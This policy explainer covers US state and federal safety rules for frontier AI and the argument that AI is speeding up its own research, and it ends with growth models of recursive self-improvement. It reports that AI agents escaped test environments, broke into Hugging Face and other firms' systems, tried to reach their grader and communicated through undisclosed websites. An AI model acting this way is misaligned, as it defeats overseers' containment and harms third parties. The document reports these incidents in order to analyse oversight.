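# Mandatory US Safety Rules for Frontier AI and the Argument from AI-Accelerated AI Development

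## What rules already apply to frontier AI developers in the United States?

In 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and researchers asked the federal government to impose binding safety rules on the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. One of their main reasons is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the technology could outpace voluntary promises and slow institutions.

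California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's introduces outside auditors from 2028. The federal government has so far relied on an executive order, an accord with six companies and a task force, and a company that ignored all three would face no fine. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, about three weeks before it signed the accord.

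### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains one. Laws need a measurable criterion, so several laws and bills use a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. The threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

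*AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to develop AI, such as by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster that work goes with AI help than without it at a given moment. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the process in which AI systems drive the development of more capable successors, which then do the same. Its definitions vary in strictness. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, whereas "fully autonomous" RSI would need no human direction. An *intelligence explosion* is progress that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

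*Internal use* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before or without public release. It matters here because most safety rules take effect when a company releases a model, and a model can help build its successor without being released.

*CAISI*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the office in the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. It matters throughout the next few paragraphs because some in Congress want a federal law that would override state laws.

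### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy institute, describes it in its explainer *California's SB 53* as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law is mostly about disclosure.

California's law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. (These definitions appear in the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database.) Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially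 modified frontier model. A large one must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

*Catastrophic risk* has an exact meaning in the statute, and the main federal bills use much the same one. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

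- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company writes its own plan. California can act against a company that breaks its plan or fails to publish one, but the state has no standard of its own for judging a plan too weak.

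California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a second analysis by the California Legislature. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the largest developers would barely notice it. The same amendments removed whistleblower protections for contractors and excused false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

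SB 53's provision on internal use is the part of the law closest to the argument about AI-accelerated research. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. They cover only catastrophic risk, so as the law is worded, a company whose models had doubled the speed of its research would have nothing to report on that basis alone.

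The rules on incidents are also narrow. Developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, but the legislature limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control of a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in like this that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage could count only under the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. That category requires the deception to have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and to have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, and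 a lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, credits California with the core disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt the same approach, and Illinois with adding independent verification of key disclosures. He calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states can build a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. OpenAI has an interest in keeping state laws aligned, and Lehane warns against a patchwork of them in the same piece, so his account emphasizes what the three states' laws have in common.

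Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Under California's law, the public learns about a developer's safety work mainly from the developer, and the Illinois audits add an outside check on those statements. The delay is a weakness if AI research is accelerating, because a company may train and replace several models before its first audit.

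The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside assessors and auditors of AI, whereas SB 53 concerns developers.

The New York and Illinois acts are statutes, so they impose legal obligations, as SB 53 does. No federal measure imposes comparable obligations on frontier AI developers.

### The June order and the secret framework

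On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The same officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

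The federal test is based on a model's hacking skill, not its training compute, so it would not cover a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at hacking.

Nobody can penalise a developer for declining. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump did tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime and fraud. Those laws are enforceable, but they don't require a developer to test a model or hold one back.

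Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration chose not to publish it, so outsiders know about it only from reporting such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. It does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and their own employees would have limited access to those models during the review.

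That last detail is the only part of the framework that seems to restrict internal use, which, as Nolan notes, critics have called a blind spot in many earlier proposals. The restriction lasts only while a nearly finished model is under review, so it would not cover any months the model had already spent helping the company's researchers.

Some critics think "voluntary" is the wrong word. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner (2026) also called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, were describing a bill that would require government approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The critics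 can be right even while section 3(c) stands, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may find an invitation hard to refuse even when refusal carries no penalty. Smaller labs also worry that customers will come to prefer models with official approval. But it is hard for outsiders to judge how strong the pressure is, because the framework was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September and when Conner wrote on 13 October.

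### What CAISI can do

CAISI evaluates models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before public release and keep studying them afterwards. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

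This is good access, but the agreements behind it are voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They allow CAISI to test what a company gives it and report what it finds, but a company that stopped cooperating would not break any safety law.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They committed to internal controls and to having internal and external auditors assess safety. The Accord does not rule out later regulation, but Trump has spoken of "self-policing".

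A signatory that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under the Accord, but there may be indirect legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If someone later sued a developer for negligence, the developer's lawyers might have to explain why it did less than its competitors had promised.

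A few days later, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the body that now handles the Accord. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the force, which is to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

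On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories, and the meeting produced a set of deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance. These deadlines are much earlier than any in the state laws, with auditors due roughly a year before Illinois's requirement begins. However, they are only promises, and the White House statement attached no consequence to missing them.

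### Other federal steps this autumn

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) did NIST's part of the work. It appears to be CAISI under a new name, since Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

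The agencies' guidance is voluntary, but it defines an incident better than SB 53 does. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. The definition doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so agents that left a test and entered another company's systems would plainly qualify, while the same event might go unreported under SB 53. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, to be able to shut agents down quickly, and to notify the government.

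On 24 November NIST asked for public comment on further draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Commerce Department issued a binding rule on 16 November, but it concerned chips. It sought to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad, as Lau and colleagues record.

In early December, mandatory safety duties were still only proposals, none of which Congress had passed. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require the NSA to review certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary June order. Hashim and colleagues count three more comprehensive proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block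 dangerous models.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish transparency reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries on internal use | Yes, civil penalties of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Disclosure duties along California's lines, from January 2027 | Yes, as state law |
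| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | Yes, as state law |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Developers of models that the NSA designates for their cyber abilities | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that have signed one | Allow testing before and after release | No safety law compels it |
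| White House Accord, overseen by the Clayton task force | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and board review | No |
| October incident practices | Organisations that train or evaluate AI agents | Prepare for, contain and report control incidents | No |

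## Who is calling for mandatory federal rules, and why now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to impose binding safety rules on frontier developers, and each reached that position in steps. In February 2026, OpenAI publicly argued for federal action by citing national security and the burden of conflicting state laws. By September, its argument was about AI speeding up AI research. Between those months, models had become much better at hacking and at research, and AI agents under test had got into other people's computers.

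### OpenAI before the summer

OpenAI first proposed federal testing as a voluntary exchange. In March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested that companies could let the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) review their models, and that the government could in return protect them from liability and state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Companies that took part would have had fewer legal duties than those that didn't.

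By 13 February 2026, Lehane was arguing for what he called "harmonization". In a Fox News op-ed, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026), he proposed that the federal government set one standard for the most powerful systems and that states keep to matters such as consumer protection and civil rights. He argued that states acting alone often have to rely on liability, which punishes a company only after the harm, whereas federal experts with access to classified systems could test a model first. He compared AI with cars, which must meet federal safety standards before they go on the road. The comparison suggests compulsory testing, but his example of prevention already at work was CAISI, whose testing is voluntary. He did not mention AI that improves AI.

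Lehane turned to the states because Congress was not moving. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described his state-by-state campaign as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for favourable federal legislation was failing. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill, which includes compulsory audits, pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

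On 3 June, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework built on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider government effort to prepare for AI-related threats. Under this plan, federal evaluation would no longer be voluntary. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, from the same month, also called for a law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to give priority to monitoring progress towards RSI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* records that the company did not want CAISI to be able to block a release and wanted federal law to displace state laws on the same risks.

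The blueprint has a practical weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring RSI or loss of control, and that OpenAI's answer was to have CAISI develop them later. Even if Congress ordered CAISI to track progress towards RSI now, CAISI would first have to decide what to measure.

In June, OpenAI already wanted mandatory evaluation and attention to recursive self-improvement, but it had not yet argued that the acceleration of AI research made voluntary commitments insufficient.

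### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its own proposal on 10 June, together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it, Amodei explained why the company had previously supported little more than disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure, he argued, would let everyone watch the risks emerge, and lawmakers could act once the risks were better understood.

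He thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He also worried that AI might change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act. That argument is based on the speed of AI in general, and he discusses automated research mainly as something that could make other risks worse.

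The framework has the same emphasis. Anthropic (2026) lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models escaping human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Its obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, which California's "large developer" tier would exclude because it is based on revenue alone.

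A covered developer would have to:

- test its models for the four risks and publish a summary of the results;
- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify each year that it has complied;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any models in internal use that are substantially riskier than those it sells;
- engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment;
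- report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 15 days.

Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, so they would be significant even for a large developer. Anthropic also wanted the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases, which OpenAI's blueprint had ruled out for CAISI. The companies also differed over state law. Anthropic asked Congress not to override it without a "rigorous" federal replacement (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

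Anthropic largely took its framework's definition of a critical safety incident from California, including the condition that loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. Within weeks there was a serious loss of control that this definition would not cover, because nobody was hurt.

### The agent incidents

During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to get into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August.

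In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into three companies' systems, and it reported a fourth case on 9 September. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication and had taken over a German website in the spring. OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks without making it public. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* includes Meta among the developers whose models reached, or tried to reach, outside systems during tests.

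In all of these cases, developers failed to contain agents they meant to keep inside a test. Because several companies were involved, it is hard to blame one careless team. The cases are also a fairly direct reason for mandatory incident reporting, since the public learned about some of them only when journalists found out.

The July incidents are poor evidence of recursive self-improvement (RSI). An agent that breaks into another company's computers has not made itself or its successor any more capable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident was "not a direct result of RSI", although it also called it a preview of the risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Someone who thinks AI research will never speed up much could still want a reporting law because of these incidents.

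The incidents matter to the argument about acceleration because they suggest what a more capable model might do if it were no better behaved. Amodei used them this way in September. But reports of break-ins are not evidence that much more capable models will arrive soon, which has to be shown separately.

### What OpenAI asked for on 9 September

OpenAI made its strongest call for legislation on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane wrote that "the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments." He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned, which Reuters expected in December.

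The federal framework he wanted would contain:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity protections;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
- greater national preparedness;
- shared measures of progress towards RSI.

He also wanted the law to require developers to demonstrate that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates what people intended or the limits they set. If a model breached another organisation's security during development or testing and reached its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This duty would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in whether or not anyone was hurt, so it would fill the gap in both California's law and Anthropic's framework.

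The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, and Lehane did not want them to be used to restrict open-weight models indirectly. His text also describes an alignment check that OpenAI introduced for its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. He did not ask Congress to require such checks of everyone, although The Next Web reported a request for mandatory alignment checks before deployment.

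Lehane wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. He cited OpenAI research showing that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, which he called "evidence of the direction of travel". He is therefore arguing for adopting binding rules early, and his argument depends on how likely the trend is to continue.

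Most of the list comes from the June blueprint, which Lehane cites as its basis, so OpenAI already held most of these positions before September. The urgency was new, and OpenAI had also changed its view of some state bills. The company endorsed four more California bills that day, and Lehane acknowledged that it had declined to endorse some of them before "the recent jump in capabilities". By the end of the day, Governor Newsom had signed two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405.

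Lehane wanted governments to establish "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not name an official who could order a company to stop. Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes. A company that completed the process and received an alarming result could still release the model, unless Congress added a power to block it.

Critics also suspected self-interest, since the largest laboratories already do most of what OpenAI wanted the law to require.

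### The standards paper of 21 September

Twelve days later OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which seemed at first sight to take some of this back. The company called on the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier AI but added, as Constantin reports, that these "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models."

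The two documents are compatible because they concern different levels of government. On 9 September Lehane asked Congress for a law that would bind American developers. The later paper was about standards that countries would write together, and OpenAI left each government to decide whether and how to put them into its own law. OpenAI compared this with aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

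Suppose the participating countries agreed on a way to measure how much of a company's AI research happens without human direction. No one would have to use it at first. Congress could then require American developers to use it and report the results, while Japan might make it voluntary or ignore it. OpenAI proposed that the standards cover this kind of measurement, human oversight of automated research, and a common way to classify and report incidents.

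The disclaimer about prerelease review rules out less than it seems to. Under OpenAI's plan, Congress could require CAISI to evaluate a model before its release. If it did, the United States would have a mandatory prerelease review, and the tests might well come from the international standards. It would not have a licensing system, because CAISI could not refuse permission for the release.

In July, Sam Altman had proposed a US-led international forum on AI standards that gave countries a stronger reason to join. It would make the technology available to nations and companies that took part and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

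### Amodei and the employees' letter

Amodei went further than Lehane in September, because he wanted developers to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry, which seems about right, because the forecast assumes that capabilities keep rising at the new pace and that alignment does not improve with them.

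He had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when others called for a pause. He argued that researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time, so they would have had little use for the extra time. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, each with a different role for government. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and he called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and according to The New Indian Express, the plan includes an antitrust waiver. Third, the United States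 and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

He did not want companies to wait for Congress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that passing laws takes time, so developers should set voluntary standards in parallel. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

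Amodei's title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group takes "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed.

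The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies take acceleration seriously, but weak evidence that they support any particular domestic law. The signatories asked for help in developing tools, and someone could sign while opposing every bill in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* records that Dean W. Ball, who signed, said he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown only makes sense if they expect progress to become much faster than that.

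### The positions at the end of November

Both companies published again on 30 November, for different audiences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

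Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote mainly for other developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said these limits could change as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that one yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. That disadvantage is also a reason for a law, since a developer that ignores a shared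 standard gains ground on those that follow it, but the post did not propose legislation.

Some members of Congress want binding rules for reasons close to Amodei's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill in June that would place binding duties on large frontier developers. Trahan told Hendrix, in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that she was frustrated to see Congress fail to keep up with technologies it knows are accelerating. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this kind of regulation is too weak. They have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). On the right, Terry, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals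 outside Anthropic.

### Public opinion

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65 percent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. Hendrix, who reports these figures, does not give the sample size or the full wording of the question.

The survey measures whether people want AI regulation in general. Someone worried about deepfakes or job losses could give the same answer as someone worried about self-improving AI, so the 65 percent cannot be counted as supporters of frontier safety rules in particular. The survey also predates the July break-in and the companies' September appeals, so it cannot show whether either changed people's minds.

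In November's midterm elections, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), reports the view that voters also sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". This evidence is more recent but harder to interpret, because people vote for many reasons and their unhappiness about AI could concern almost anything from data centres to extinction. Still, Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill, and from January they will decide what comes to a vote.

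## How could AI speed up its own development?

AI could speed up its own development by doing part of the research that improves it. Better AI then does more of that research, or does it faster, and the cycle repeats. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add enough research effort to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. According to the fullest calculation so far, from September 2026, the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration. According to a newer one, from October, recent trends are almost exactly at the threshold for sustained acceleration.

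### The feedback loop

The loop begins when an AI system does research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and suggesting changes. (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files.) The developer uses the results to build a better model, which can do tasks the previous model couldn't. The new model may also need less computing power for the old tasks, so the developer can run more copies on the same chips. The loop then repeats with more research capacity.

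In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this passage and dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, each improvement may take longer than the one before, or progress may have to wait for something the machine cannot supply itself, such as chips. Good's argument gives a reason to think AI could speed up its own development, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

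His wording can also suggest a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers. On this view, AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that the loop sustains itself.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on software, meaning everything except the chips: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the code that lets the model use tools. Software gains need no new factories, so they could come quickly. Eth and Davidson warn that these gains could soon make rules based on computing power out of date. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, existing laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations will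 miss models they were written to cover.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

Suppose a developer gives its researchers an AI tool that doubles their pace. Progress then continues at twice the old rate, which is a one-off speed-up. If next year's model triples their original pace and the following year's quadruples it, the speed-up is growing. It might level off once AI has taken over the easier tasks, or it might keep growing, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

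Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster without any more people or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term, and two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that people use it for anything from any feedback at all to faster-than-exponential growth. An announcement that RSI has begun therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term.

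Even a one-off speed-up could be large. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the developer would suddenly have far more research labour than the whole field has today. They guess that software efficiency might then double every one or two months, instead of about every six.

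The condition about matching a top researcher matters a great deal because early systems might need thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this gap to shrink quickly as efficiency improves.

### Why automating most of the work may not be enough

An AI that does most research tasks very fast can still leave research as a whole fairly slow. If a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, the total speed-up is

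1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster than people did. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 20 for the human part and 8 for the automated part, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the AI were a hundred times faster, the project would still take 20.8 days. The speed-up cannot exceed 5 times, however fast the AI becomes, because the human part still takes 20 days.

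Tasks that don't improve slow overall progress and come to take up most of the time or cost, which economists call a Baumol effect. The best remedy is to automate more of them. If AI does 95 percent of the tasks, the maximum speedup rises to 20 times. Eth and Davidson reach the same number by reasoning that human researchers could then put all their time into the remaining 5 percent, which would get twenty times as much effort as before.

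Real research is more flexible than the formula, which assumes that every project needs the same fixed mix of tasks. Researchers can often substitute tasks that have become easier for those that are still difficult, for instance by running many rough tests instead of thinking hard about one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for some of this substitution. Under its main assumption about how easily one task can replace another, automating 80 percent of the work would raise the ceiling from 5 to about 62 times the human-only output. But research would approach that ceiling only if the developer had practically unlimited computing power to run its AI researchers.

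Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. He defines *capability* as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* as how much work it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone means the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, with no more AI labour than before. For progress to keep accelerating, both have to improve fast enough.

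He has a good reason for splitting them. Earlier models added up all research labour in a single quantity. Anyone who has worked in a laboratory would probably reject the implication that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose now that AI does all of the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on those chips, and let *E* be the research effort. A standard equation from the economics of growth gives the growth rate of *A* as proportional to

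E^λ × A^(−β).

λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better. Improvements get harder to find because each idea can be discovered only once and researchers tend to find the easy ones early.

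Because AI does the research, effort *E* rises in proportion to software quality *A*, so software that is twice as good supplies twice the effort. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As *A* rises, growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson work through one case on each side. They assume that the first doubling of software takes a month and ignore duplicated work, so λ is 1.

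With r = 3, β is one third. When *A* doubles, research effort doubles too, but further progress becomes 1.26 times harder (2^(1/3)). Growth is then about 1.6 times faster (2/1.26), so the next doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last.

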